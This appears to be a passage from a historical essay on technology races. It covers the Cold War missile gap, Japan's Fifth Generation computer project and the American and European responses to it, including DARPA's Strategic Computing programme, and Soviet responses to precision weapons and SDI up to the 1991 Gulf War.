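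Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile strength. In February 1959 he announced that it had organised "the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and he liked to say that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted his claim of mass production as fact, according to an internal history reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird).

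### Where the number 500 came from

The missile gap grew out of an earlier scare about bombers. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers, though the Soviets may have flown the same aircraft past more than once (nobody has confirmed it). Air force intelligence assumed that the factory built them in batches of ten, and the official forecast rose to 500 bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then studied photographs of the tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none in 15 to 19, so the factory was building in batches of five.

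Sputnik was in orbit by the time the economists won this argument, and most analysts decided that Moscow must be building missiles instead of bombers. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, says that air force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies judged in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (Office of the Historian) that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen both numbers arbitrarily, to give some measure of Soviet industrial capacity, and were not predicting how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Politicians seldom made that distinction. That same month Senator John F. Kennedy, borrowing the term from an army general, warned of a "gap" whose most critical years would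 be 1960 to 1964 (Kennedy, 1958).

The table gives later forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers and the numbers analysts eventually established. The figures come from Bird and Bird, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the estimate that settled the matter.

| Date of forecast | Mid-1961, CIA or majority | Mid-1961, air force | Mid-1963, CIA or majority | Mid-1963, air force |
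|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | **4** | **91** | **91** |

Evidence against the high forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had existed since 1958. A new missile needs many test flights before soldiers can rely on it, and by August of that year the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director that this count must be too low. In his firm's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests, so a country about to deploy hundreds must have carried out more than six. Lanphier was right that the count was inconsistent with the forecast, but the error was in the forecast.

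The agencies were slow to accept this because the absence of evidence had several possible explanations, and each armed service preferred the one that suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the air force would own. The army and navy, which competed with the air force for money, forecast only 50 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, and by June 1961 they put the number at "a few". They came closest to the truth, but other officials discounted their figures as self-interested. A draft *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) from the CIA argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blames the way the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight affected everyone from analysts to the public. The CIA had its own reputation to protect, but the bomber forecasts support its argument, since analysts expected a huge Soviet bomber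 force before there were any missiles to count.

### What Khrushchev wanted, and what he got

Khrushchev bluffed because he felt weak. The historian Timothy Naftali, who has worked with Soviet leadership records, said in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to strike first. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut his conventional forces, spend more on consumers and invest in missiles that would take years to develop. Until the missiles were ready, he needed the Americans to think he already had them.

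Khrushchev also hoped to use the supposed lead to change the status of Berlin. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a German settlement that would end their military presence in West Berlin, through which large numbers of East Germans were leaving for the West. He had some reason to think missile threats worked. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Moscow had hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, and both soon withdrew from Egypt, although American financial pressure probably mattered much more.

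The NATO allies jointly refused Khrushchev's demand, and the deadline passed. He did get a foreign ministers' conference and, in September 1959, a tour of the United States, the first by a Soviet leader. But Western troops stayed in Berlin. He set a second deadline in June 1961, and President Kennedy reinforced the garrison and called up some 150,000 reservists. In August East Germany closed the border and began to build the Berlin Wall. The wall stopped the flight of refugees, the most urgent problem, but the East Germans could build it because Soviet troops surrounded the city, as they had during the blockade of 1948. Khrushchev dropped the deadline on October 17.

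Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly exposed the bluff. He said the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much destructive power as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. American heavy bombers alone numbered 600, according to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*. Khrushchev had retreated before the speech, so it cannot explain his retreat, though a newspaper columnist had published the gist of the new American estimate in September.

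The Soviet Union's lack of long-range missiles only partly explains why the threats failed. When the first deadline expired in 1959, the allies refused the Soviet demands even though most of Washington still expected a large Soviet missile force within a few years. Part of the threat was also real. By 1961 the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe, yet Western European governments did not abandon Berlin.

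Naftali thinks that exposing the bluff led to the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev could no longer frighten the Americans with missiles he did not have, so in 1962 he put pressure on them around the world instead. The medium-range missiles he already had could reach American cities from Cuba. He also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, so the speech was probably one of several causes.

### The American reply

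Within a year, Sputnik led to two new agencies and an education law. In February 1958 the Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which at first worked mainly on space and missile defence. In September Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly a billion dollars over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had wanted such a law for years, and they got the votes because of Sputnik. The civilian space agency, NASA, opened in October and took over about 8,000 employees and an annual budget of about $100 million from an older aeronautics agency. People still call a rival's surprising success a "Sputnik moment", as they did with the program AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go in 2016 and with Claude Mythos in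 2026.

Sputnik is less clearly responsible for the missiles. Atlas had held the highest national priority since 1955. In his *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* on the progress made in 1957, defense secretary Neil McElroy expected Atlas to be ready in June 1959 and the first Polaris missile submarine in October 1960, too soon for weapons designed from scratch after October 1957. But he also reported that the department had accelerated every ballistic missile programme except one. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that received initial or extra funding because of the Soviet successes. Minuteman, the cheap solid-fuel missile that later made up most of the force, was approved in early 1958, although air force engineers had begun work on it earlier.

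When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. It had 170 ICBMs during the Cuban crisis in October 1962, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*. The Soviet Union had 38 launchers in the summer of 1962. By 1967 the American force had grown to 1,000 Minutemen, 54 larger Titan missiles and 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

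Khrushchev's boasts required almost no resources, but they helped persuade the United States, a richer rival, to build weapons that left the Soviet Union further behind. A mistaken belief in a Soviet lead was enough to speed up the arms race.

### Searching for missiles that were not there

From 1956 the CIA flew U-2 aircraft over the Soviet Union, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. In August 1957 a U-2 following a railway line through Kazakhstan photographed the ICBM test range in the distance, and another flew directly over it two days after the Soviet announcement. The cameras recorded fine detail, but each flight covered only a narrow strip of the country. There were 24 flights over Soviet territory in four years. Eisenhower suspended them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped for arms control talks.

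One photograph can prove that a missile base exists, but ruling out hundreds of others requires looking almost everywhere. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The air force answered, correctly, that the U-2 had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. On May 1 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, a suspected base that turned out to be real, and the overflights ended.

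Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, solved the problem of coverage. Sputnik had already crossed other countries without permission, which made it awkward for Moscow to object when American satellites did the same. Eisenhower approved Corona in February 1958. After a long run of failures, the fourteenth attempt, in August 1960, returned 20 pounds of film with more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but a missile base is large, and analysts knew from the test range what one should look like.

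By September 1961 the agencies judged that they had good photographic coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM bases were likely. Many suspected sites were empty, and others were still under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had told them that spring that the missile gap was a hoax. Analysts would not rely on his word alone, but together with the photographs it convinced everyone except the air force.

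Satellite photographs could show what the Soviet Union had built, but not what its leaders would order next or what was inside buildings. Some air force officers insisted that the Soviets had hidden missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. Such missiles would have been of little use without launch equipment, supplies and a command post, and the photographs showed no sign of these.

Secrecy also limited how far reconnaissance could calm the public. Eisenhower doubted the gap because he had seen U-2 photographs and knew how the bomber scare had ended, but he could not explain this to Congress without revealing illegal flights over Soviet territory. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the popular story that Kennedy was uninformed about the gap until he became president. Better briefings might not have changed Kennedy's campaign much, because in August 1960 the CIA still expected the Soviets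 to have 150 launchers by the following summer.

### Why the United States kept building

Gilpatric told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that by February or March 1961 he and defense secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that the United States was ahead in missiles. McNamara said so at an informal meeting with reporters, which embarrassed the White House for a few days. The administration still built a thousand Minuteman missiles.

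The air force had a strong interest in a large missile programme and could defend one against almost any evidence. More Soviet missiles meant more targets to hit and more American missiles lost in an attack, and the air force could cite both as reasons for a bigger force. The general who ran the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, so 1,000 could seem restrained by comparison.

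Kennedy's campaign also made the missile programme hard to stop. He had accused the previous administration of letting the country fall behind, and cutting the programme would have let his opponents accuse him of the same thing. In private he asked McNamara why the country needed so many missiles. According to Naftali in the JFK Library discussion, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk a new Soviet programme that might leave the United States behind four years later.

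The American missile buildup had some strategic basis, since missiles take years to build. The September 1961 estimate that ended fears of a missile gap also judged that the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, had argued in 1959 that the total number of missiles mattered less than how many would survive a surprise attack. Bombers parked on open airfields were vulnerable to even a modest Soviet force. This was a good reason to put missiles in submarines and underground silos, as the United States did, but a weaker reason to build a thousand of them when the Soviet Union had a few dozen. The size of the force probably owed more to the air force and electoral politics.

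The Soviet Union eventually built the force that Americans had feared. It had 1,527 ICBM launchers by October 1972, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972). This time American analysts had underestimated the Soviet buildup. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says they failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

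Wohlstetter (1974) used this record to argue against the idea that exaggerated fears drive arms races. He pointed out that the Americans underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap, and that their spending on strategic weapons fell after a high plateau between 1956 and 1961. His figures show that spending did not rise endlessly, but the plateau covers the years of the bomber and missile scares, when one would expect fear to have had the most effect. Whether the American build-up caused the Soviet one remains in dispute. Kaplan thinks it may have encouraged the Soviet build-up, while others think the Soviets would have built the missiles anyway. The retreat from Cuba in 1962 gave Soviet leaders a further reason to want them.

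## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the replies to them, 1981 to 1993

In October 1981 Japanese officials told an international conference in Tokyo that their country would build a new kind of computer that could reason. Within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had started large computing programmes, and many of the people asking for the money cited Japan. They treated it as a race for AI, more than thirty years before the present one, and in the United States the race was partly military. Japan did not lead in AI when the race began or when it ended.

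### Computers that reason

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992. The ministry had helped Japanese firms win the memory chip market and hoped to do the same for computers as a whole. According to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), it also wanted to answer the charge that Japan only copied American inventions. Engineers sorted earlier computers into four generations by their electronic parts, from vacuum tubes to microchips, but the fifth would differ in what it could do. Its planned uses were civilian, such as making small firms more productive, supporting medical care for an ageing population and translating between languages.

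The researchers built on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose a program contains the facts that a certain ship is in Oslo and that ice has closed Oslo's harbour, and the rule that a ship in a closed harbour cannot sail. If a user asks which ships cannot sail, the computer finds the answer, although nobody wrote a procedure for finding it. When several rules might apply, a program in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, tries one and goes back to try another if the first fails.

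A hard problem can take millions of such steps. Logic machines of the early 1980s performed about 10,000 a second. The Japanese wanted at least 100 million a second, and hoped to reach that speed by running many processors in parallel. The government spent a little over 50 billion yen on the project, roughly $400 million.

### "Chicken little" goes to Congress

*The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, did more than any other book to alarm Americans. They argued that the wealth of nations had depended on land, labour and capital and would come to depend on knowledge. In their view, computers that could reason would multiply the value of what a country knew, so the country with the best ones would gain in every industry and in defence. Japan had a national plan to build such computers, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned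 that the United States would fall behind unless it made a similar effort.

An extract in Creative Computing (1984) compared the AI of the day to the first motor cars, which needed constant cranking and wrenching. In this analogy, the Japanese would improve and mass-produce the machine, as Henry Ford had, and would also supply the roads and petrol stations. But Ford started with a car that already worked, while the most successful AI products of the early 1980s each worked only in one narrow field. These were expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists.

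Feigenbaum also had a stake, because DARPA, the Pentagon research agency founded after Sputnik, had long funded his work. He recommended it to Congress as one of the bodies that could meet the Japanese challenge. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. In April 1983 DARPA asked for $50 million to start a new computing programme, and a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told DARPA's director to spend substantially more.

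### How DARPA used the threat

DARPA had wanted such a programme anyway. The fullest account is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding before it was finished. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress after the lean budgets of the 1970s. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was announcing its own project.

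Both men went to Japan and came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind the United States in AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. They still invoked the threat from Japan. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument.

The drafts of the plan show how easily one threat could replace another. In September 1982 Kahn justified the spending by citing competition with Japan. The draft of May 1983 cited the Soviet Union instead, although the research still covered the same three fields. Cooper was promoting a threat he did not believe in, unlike many officials during the missile gap, who had believed the forecasts they passed on.

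Japan probably made Congress quicker to fund DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, but had much less influence on what DARPA bought. Roland and Shiman trace the programme to Kahn's view of the technology, President Reagan's defence build-up, the Japanese announcement and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They think it futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without any one of these. Congress approved it in December 1983, and DARPA spent $1.0 billion on it over the next ten years.

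### Three promises to the armed services

Kahn wanted to fund basic research and see what uses emerged. Cooper thought neither generals nor members of Congress would accept that, so the final plan promised three military systems. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists them as a robotic vehicle for the army, a "pilot's associate" for the air force and battle management software for the navy.

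The autonomous land vehicle was supposed to drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. DARPA's planners estimated that this would take an expert system with 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vision system would need to carry out at least 10 billion instructions a second, while the computers of the day managed 30 to 40 million.

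The aerospace company Martin Marietta built an eight-ton self-driving vehicle and first demonstrated it in May 1985. It could follow a road, but not reliably. Its software could distinguish tarmac from dirt until other heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the tarmac. Shadows, repair patches and the glitter of low autumn sun on pebbles in the road surface also caused trouble. One steering program assumed that the ground was flat and failed on hills. Its replacement handled hills but not curves, and the next one handled curves but ran too slowly on the onboard computers. Frequent public demonstrations made matters worse because the engineers worked on passing the next one instead of developing the more general methods they needed. DARPA eventually cancelled the vehicle, while a cheaper series of research vans at Carnegie Mellon University continued.

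The pilot's associate was meant to help with everything from navigation to combat tactics, and had to keep up with a fighter aircraft in real time. It yielded some useful components before DARPA cancelled it too. The naval system did best, and by the late 1980s the Pacific Fleet was using two of its expert systems extensively for planning and analysis. They worked from reports and databases and did not have to interpret camera images, the task that caused the land vehicle to fail.

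### Companies, Britain and Europe

American companies organised their own reply. In 1982 the head of the computer maker Control Data called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, and they founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to do joint research. Companies that paid for a project received exclusive rights to its patents for three years. Congress helped in 1984 by reducing the antitrust damages that firms risked when they cooperated on research.

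| Programme | Years | Money | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | just over 50 billion yen (about $400 million) | Logic programming on parallel computers |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion | Chips, parallel computers, AI and three military systems |
| MCC, American companies | from 1983 | $300 million in its first eight years | Chip packaging, software, computer design |
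| Alvey, Britain | 1984–1990 | about £350 million, more than half from the government | Chips, software, expert systems, ease of use |
| ESPRIT, European Community, first phase | 1984–1988 | about 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's forerunner), half from industry | Chips, software, office and factory systems |

Britain's Alvey programme was named after John Alvey, the British Telecom executive who chaired the committee that proposed it. Japan had invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project, and a British delegation attended the Tokyo conference to explore the offer, but the government decided to fund joint projects between British companies and universities instead. These projects strengthened their links but did not save the industry. In 1990, the year the programme ended, the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

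ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology, was a reply to American firms as much as to Japanese ones. It got European companies used to working together and helped them agree on technical standards, but Europe's computer makers did not catch up. In the American research consortium MCC, member companies joined and left. Its longest-lived project was Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as millions of rules. Cyc later became a separate company.

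### Why the effort faded

The Japanese team built a series of parallel computers, but had to give up part of the original idea to make them work. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) recounts that the project moved from Prolog to its own language, KL1. A KL1 program checks the conditions for a rule, commits to it and cannot go back to try another. This makes it much easier to divide the work among many processors, but it gives up the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for AI. The name was short for "kernel language" because the team hoped to add the search back later, but it never did.

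The computers also had no buyers. Japanese companies refused to turn them into products, according to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009). Customers would have had to adopt an unfamiliar programming language to use a specialised machine, while ordinary computers ran their existing software and were becoming faster and cheaper every year. Japan mainly gained expertise, including a generation of researchers trained in fields where it had been weak.

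DARPA made a similar mistake about hardware. It bought researchers expensive computers designed for LISP, the main American AI language, just as the field was turning to general-purpose workstations. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, had anticipated this shift. In a 1984 report for the Pentagon, he recommended powerful small computers of the kind the market was already improving, and warned against committing a generation of young scientists to problems that were not yet ready to be solved.

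Some of the American research succeeded. By late 1989 a DARPA-funded program could recognise a thousand spoken words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy. The parallel computers became very fast, and one that Intel built for DARPA set a speed record in May 1991. But they were hard to program and suited only certain kinds of problem. Kahn had hoped for a general expert system that users could adapt to any task, but nobody managed to build one, and faster hardware did not help much because the software itself was inadequate.

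Strategic Computing lost money and interest in the second half of the 1980s. Congress passed a deficit-reduction law in 1985, and the cuts fell heavily on the programme because Reagan protected missile defence. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought expert systems showed little promise and cut AI further. DARPA turned to high-performance computing for science and let Strategic Computing lapse in June 1993, with little notice. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, presents the programme as a warning for military AI today. By Roland and Shiman's account, the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during these years, but many other programmes and companies contributed, and Japan had chosen a poor approach before the United States responded.

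### A rival that was also an ally

Japan depended on the United States for its defence and was not building a weapon. It did not use the project to make demands of other states, and it did not answer Strategic Computing with a military programme, so this was not an arms race in the strict sense. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a state can use a lead in AI to coerce an enemy. It is better evidence that a research plan alone can prompt other governments to respond. Japan had no working machine to show when it announced its plan, but within three years several governments had committed far more money than Japan went on to spend.

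Some American officials did worry about Japan's lead in memory chips, which was real. If American chip makers went out of business, the Pentagon might have to buy parts for its weapons from Japan, which could then have controlled access to them. This fear led to government support for American chip manufacturing and outlasted the alarm about reasoning machines.

The US government never settled whether DARPA should be involved in economic competition with Japan. Craig Fields, the agency's director from 1989, thought the next threat would be economic and might come from Japan, as his deputy and successor Victor Reis recalled in an interview with DARPA (2007). Fields used DARPA money to support an American firm that was talking to Japanese investors. President George H. W. Bush's White House objected to the government picking winners in a commercial market, and Fields lost his job in April 1990.

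### DART and the Gulf War

The programme's most celebrated product, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), came late. It helped military planners work out which ships and aircraft should carry which units, how to load them and where delays would arise. Skilled staff had spent days or weeks doing this mostly by hand, but with DART they could do it in hours and compare several plans. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American military used DART to plan the move of VII Corps, a large armoured force, from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

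People often say that DART's work in the war repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. *Smart Planning* (Tate 1996) traces a larger claim to a US Department of Commerce report of August 1994, which credited DART with repaying all US government investment in AI research over thirty years. Roland and Shiman repeat a much smaller claim, that DART "is said to" have justified the AI spending within Strategic Computing alone. Neither account gives a calculation, which would have to estimate what the move would have cost with the old methods.

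Tate may also not have been impartial, since he was an AI planning researcher introducing a volume of papers from the research programme that had produced DART. Reis, who ran DARPA during the war, described its wartime work at some length in 2007 but did not mention DART. He talked about infrared beacons that kept American aircraft from firing on American vehicles, and about a computer simulation of a tank battle. The omission is weak evidence because he was speaking sixteen years later, though one might expect him to remember a tool that had paid for decades of research.

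The evidence that DART was useful is much stronger than the evidence that it repaid the money spent on AI research. DART was more modest than the three systems DARPA had promised in 1983. The agency started it after the more ambitious projects had run into trouble, and DART's designers left the decisions to human planners.

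## Precision weapons and the 1991 Gulf War: the Soviet and Chinese replies

VII Corps, the armoured force that DART helped to move from Europe, destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks in February 1991 and lost 47 people. Many observers credited this result to a new way of fighting, in which sensors and computers guide weapons to targets, often far behind the front. The United States had been developing it since the 1970s for use against the Soviet Union, so Soviet generals began responding long before the Gulf War. Chinese generals began in earnest after it.

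### How a reconnaissance-strike complex works

Soviet writers called the new system a reconnaissance-strike complex. First, a sensor finds the target. For example, a radar on an aircraft flying behind its own lines can detect moving vehicles more than a hundred kilometres away. Computers combine the radar's reports with others, calculate where the vehicles are heading and send a position to a weapon within range. A guided missile or bomb then flies to that position and, if it has its own sensor, searches for the target there.

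Speed matters as much as accuracy when striking a moving target. A tank column moving at 20 kilometres an hour travels five kilometres in fifteen minutes, so even a perfectly accurate missile will miss if it is aimed at where the column was fifteen minutes earlier.

The United States wanted such weapons because the Soviet army in Europe was much larger than NATO's. Soviet planners meant to attack in waves, or echelons. The first would break through, and the rest would follow through the gaps. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, by Dima Adamsky, an Israeli scholar of military innovation, recounts that by the mid-1970s NATO and the US Army had concluded that their conventional forces could not stop this attack. They decided to hit the later echelons before those forces reached the front. The US Army made this its doctrine in 1982 under the name AirLand Battle. It was meant to offset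 Soviet numbers without NATO having to match the Soviet army tank for tank.

DARPA tested the idea from 1978 to 1982 in a programme called Assault Breaker. An airborne radar followed vehicles behind the front, a ground station processed the data, and a missile flew to the area and released small bombs that used their own sensors to look for tanks. In a test in New Mexico in late 1982, five of these bombs hit five tanks, but the tanks were standing still, which made them much easier to hit than they would have been in a war. The United States never fielded Assault Breaker as a single weapon, but it led to a radar aircraft and a missile that served in the Gulf in 1991.

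### Ogarkov's warning

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, took precision weapons more seriously than many Americans did. By the mid-1970s Soviet theorists had concluded that new technology was bringing a revolution in warfare, and they saw the American work on these weapons as confirmation. Soviet military intelligence warned in 1978 that NATO might soon achieve a technological surprise. According to American specialists whom Adamsky cites, Soviet officers who analysed the American tests greatly overestimated what the United States had achieved, because they mistook separate projects for one coherent system. American analysts later studied the Soviet writings and borrowed parts of the theory, which helped the United States understand its own weapons.

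In May 1984 Ogarkov told the army newspaper *Red Star* that new conventional weapons were becoming "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction". He also thought nuclear weapons were losing their military use, because a country that struck first would suffer devastating retaliation however many of its enemy's missiles it destroyed. FitzGerald (1986), in *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*, found similar views among other Soviet commanders, though some compared the new weapons only with short-range nuclear ones. Ogarkov had been pressing for new technology since 1971, so his warning was also an argument for spending money on it.

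The Soviet army worked out two replies. One was to match NATO by building reconnaissance-strike complexes of its own, which it practised using in large exercises in 1983 and 1984. The other was to offset NATO's weapons with a tactic that needed much less new equipment. Armoured divisions would break into NATO's rear early in a war and attack command posts and missile units, instead of waiting behind the front to be hit. The army first tried this in an exercise in 1981.

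The Soviet Union never managed to match American precision weapons on a large scale. *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Ogarkov stressing that the United States had been first with one strategic weapon after another. The Soviet Union had caught up each time, in four years with the atomic bomb and, by his dates, in seven with ballistic missile submarines. In each case the state could concentrate its best people and factories on one project, but precision weapons needed large quantities of reliable microelectronics and armed forces full of people who could use computers. In the mid-1980s Ogarkov conceded that there were not yet enough of the new weapons to reorganise the army around them.

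The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled Ogarkov telling him in the early 1980s that Soviet leaders feared computers would let people spread information without permission, and that catching up would require economic and then political reforms they did not want. This is one man's recollection of a private talk, but it fits what happened. The General Staff asked for more money and for control over industrial priorities, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on the armed forces.

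By then the reform had lost its strongest advocate, Ogarkov, whom the leadership moved to a lesser command in September 1984. Adamsky blames a long feud with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over the invasion of Afghanistan, procurement and control of the General Staff. Many people in the West assumed that Ogarkov's demands for new technology were the reason, but FitzGerald found no sign of a dispute about technology within the Soviet military.

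### Did "Star Wars" bankrupt the Soviet Union?

A second technological challenge came on March 23, 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars". It was a research programme for shooting down Soviet missiles in flight, partly with lasers and interceptors in space. Many Americans believe that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to keep up. If they are right, SDI is the best case on record of a technological lead defeating a great power without a war.

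Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that writing on SDI long relied almost entirely on American sources. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers show that the Soviet Union first chose to respond in kind, then largely abandoned that response.

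In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based missile defences and the other for weapons in space. They were meant to provide the technology for a layered missile defence by 1995, in case the country decided to build one. The effort was comparable to SDI on paper, but most of the projects already existed, some since the 1970s, and the defence ministries had bundled them together to secure their funding. The programmes even included the Mir space station. Most of the new projects never got beyond paper studies.

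The best-known project was Skif, an anti-satellite laser begun in 1976. Engineers had no laser suitable for space, so they prepared a test craft without a working weapon. By the time it was ready, Gorbachev was trying to persuade the United States to limit weapons in space, and officials cancelled most of the craft's experiments. It was launched on May 15, 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

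The offsetting reply took shape after Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. Two days later the Politburo, the party's top committee, asked for ways to defeat a missile defence, and the Defence Council received detailed plans in July 1987. SDI's designers hoped to hit missiles in the first minutes of flight, while their engines were burning and before they released their warheads. Soviet engineers proposed engines that would burn out sooner and missiles that would spin, so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They also studied giving a heavy missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face eight targets instead of one in the short time it had to shoot. Other weapons would attack the American satellites from the ground.

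Most of these measures used proven technology and were fairly cheap. The Soviet Union did not have to carry out its missile plans, because the United States never built the defence the missiles were meant to defeat. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, finds no evidence that SDI or the reply to it added substantially to the already heavy burden of Soviet military spending.

In Podvig's reading, SDI delayed arms control agreements rather than giving the United States leverage in negotiations. At Reykjavik, the Soviet Union offered deep cuts in its nuclear forces but insisted on limits to SDI. Reagan refused, and the offer lapsed. A year later, Moscow dropped its objections and signed a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev wanted the cuts anyway, and Soviet leaders were confident enough to proceed because they knew that cheap countermeasures to SDI existed.

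Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that the programme played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. He was not a neutral judge, but Podvig's documents cannot rule out every such influence, because an official's papers on weapons programmes may not record Gorbachev's private worries. The claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union is easier to test, because it implies a large increase in Soviet spending, which Podvig did not find.

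Soviet efforts to counter SDI also produced weapons that outlasted it. The Soviet Union put an improved anti-satellite system into service in April 1991. In 1990 it twice tested a warhead that glides through the upper atmosphere to evade defences. Russia tested the glider again in 2004, this time presenting it as an answer to newer American missile defences.

### Six weeks in 1991

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one of the largest armies in the world and mostly Soviet equipment. A coalition of the United States and 38 other countries fought Iraq from January 17 to February 28, 1991, according to *The Victor* (Jamieson, 2015). Coalition aircraft bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before a four-day ground campaign.

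The coalition had 795,000 troops and lost 240 in the fighting, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel had lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate in its quick victory of 1967. Every published forecast of coalition losses was too high, the closest by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten. Some official projections were reportedly too high by a factor of more than 200.

Iraqi losses are much less certain. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1991 that about 100,000 Iraqi soldiers had died, but said the figure could be wrong by half or more. Most later studies give much lower numbers.

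Television audiences saw guided bombs fly through doors and ventilation shafts, although more than nine in ten coalition bombs were unguided. Other information technology also helped coalition forces. Thermal sights, which detect heat, let tank crews see at night and through dust, and early GPS receivers helped units navigate empty desert. Soviet officers who had spent years writing about a coming revolution in warfare thought they had now seen it happen. American officers drew the same conclusion, and many began to speak of a "revolution in military affairs", in which the side with better information would win quickly and with few losses.

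### Technology or Iraqi mistakes?

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle challenged this view in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He used new official histories and a minute-by-minute reconstruction of one tank battle to ask why so few coalition soldiers had died.

Bombing had not removed the opposition. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost less than a quarter of its tanks to air attack. Better tanks could not explain the result either. Most of the US Marines' tanks were a 1960s model without thermal sights, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in California, American units in modern tanks nearly always lost mock battles to a well-trained opponent using simulated Soviet tanks.

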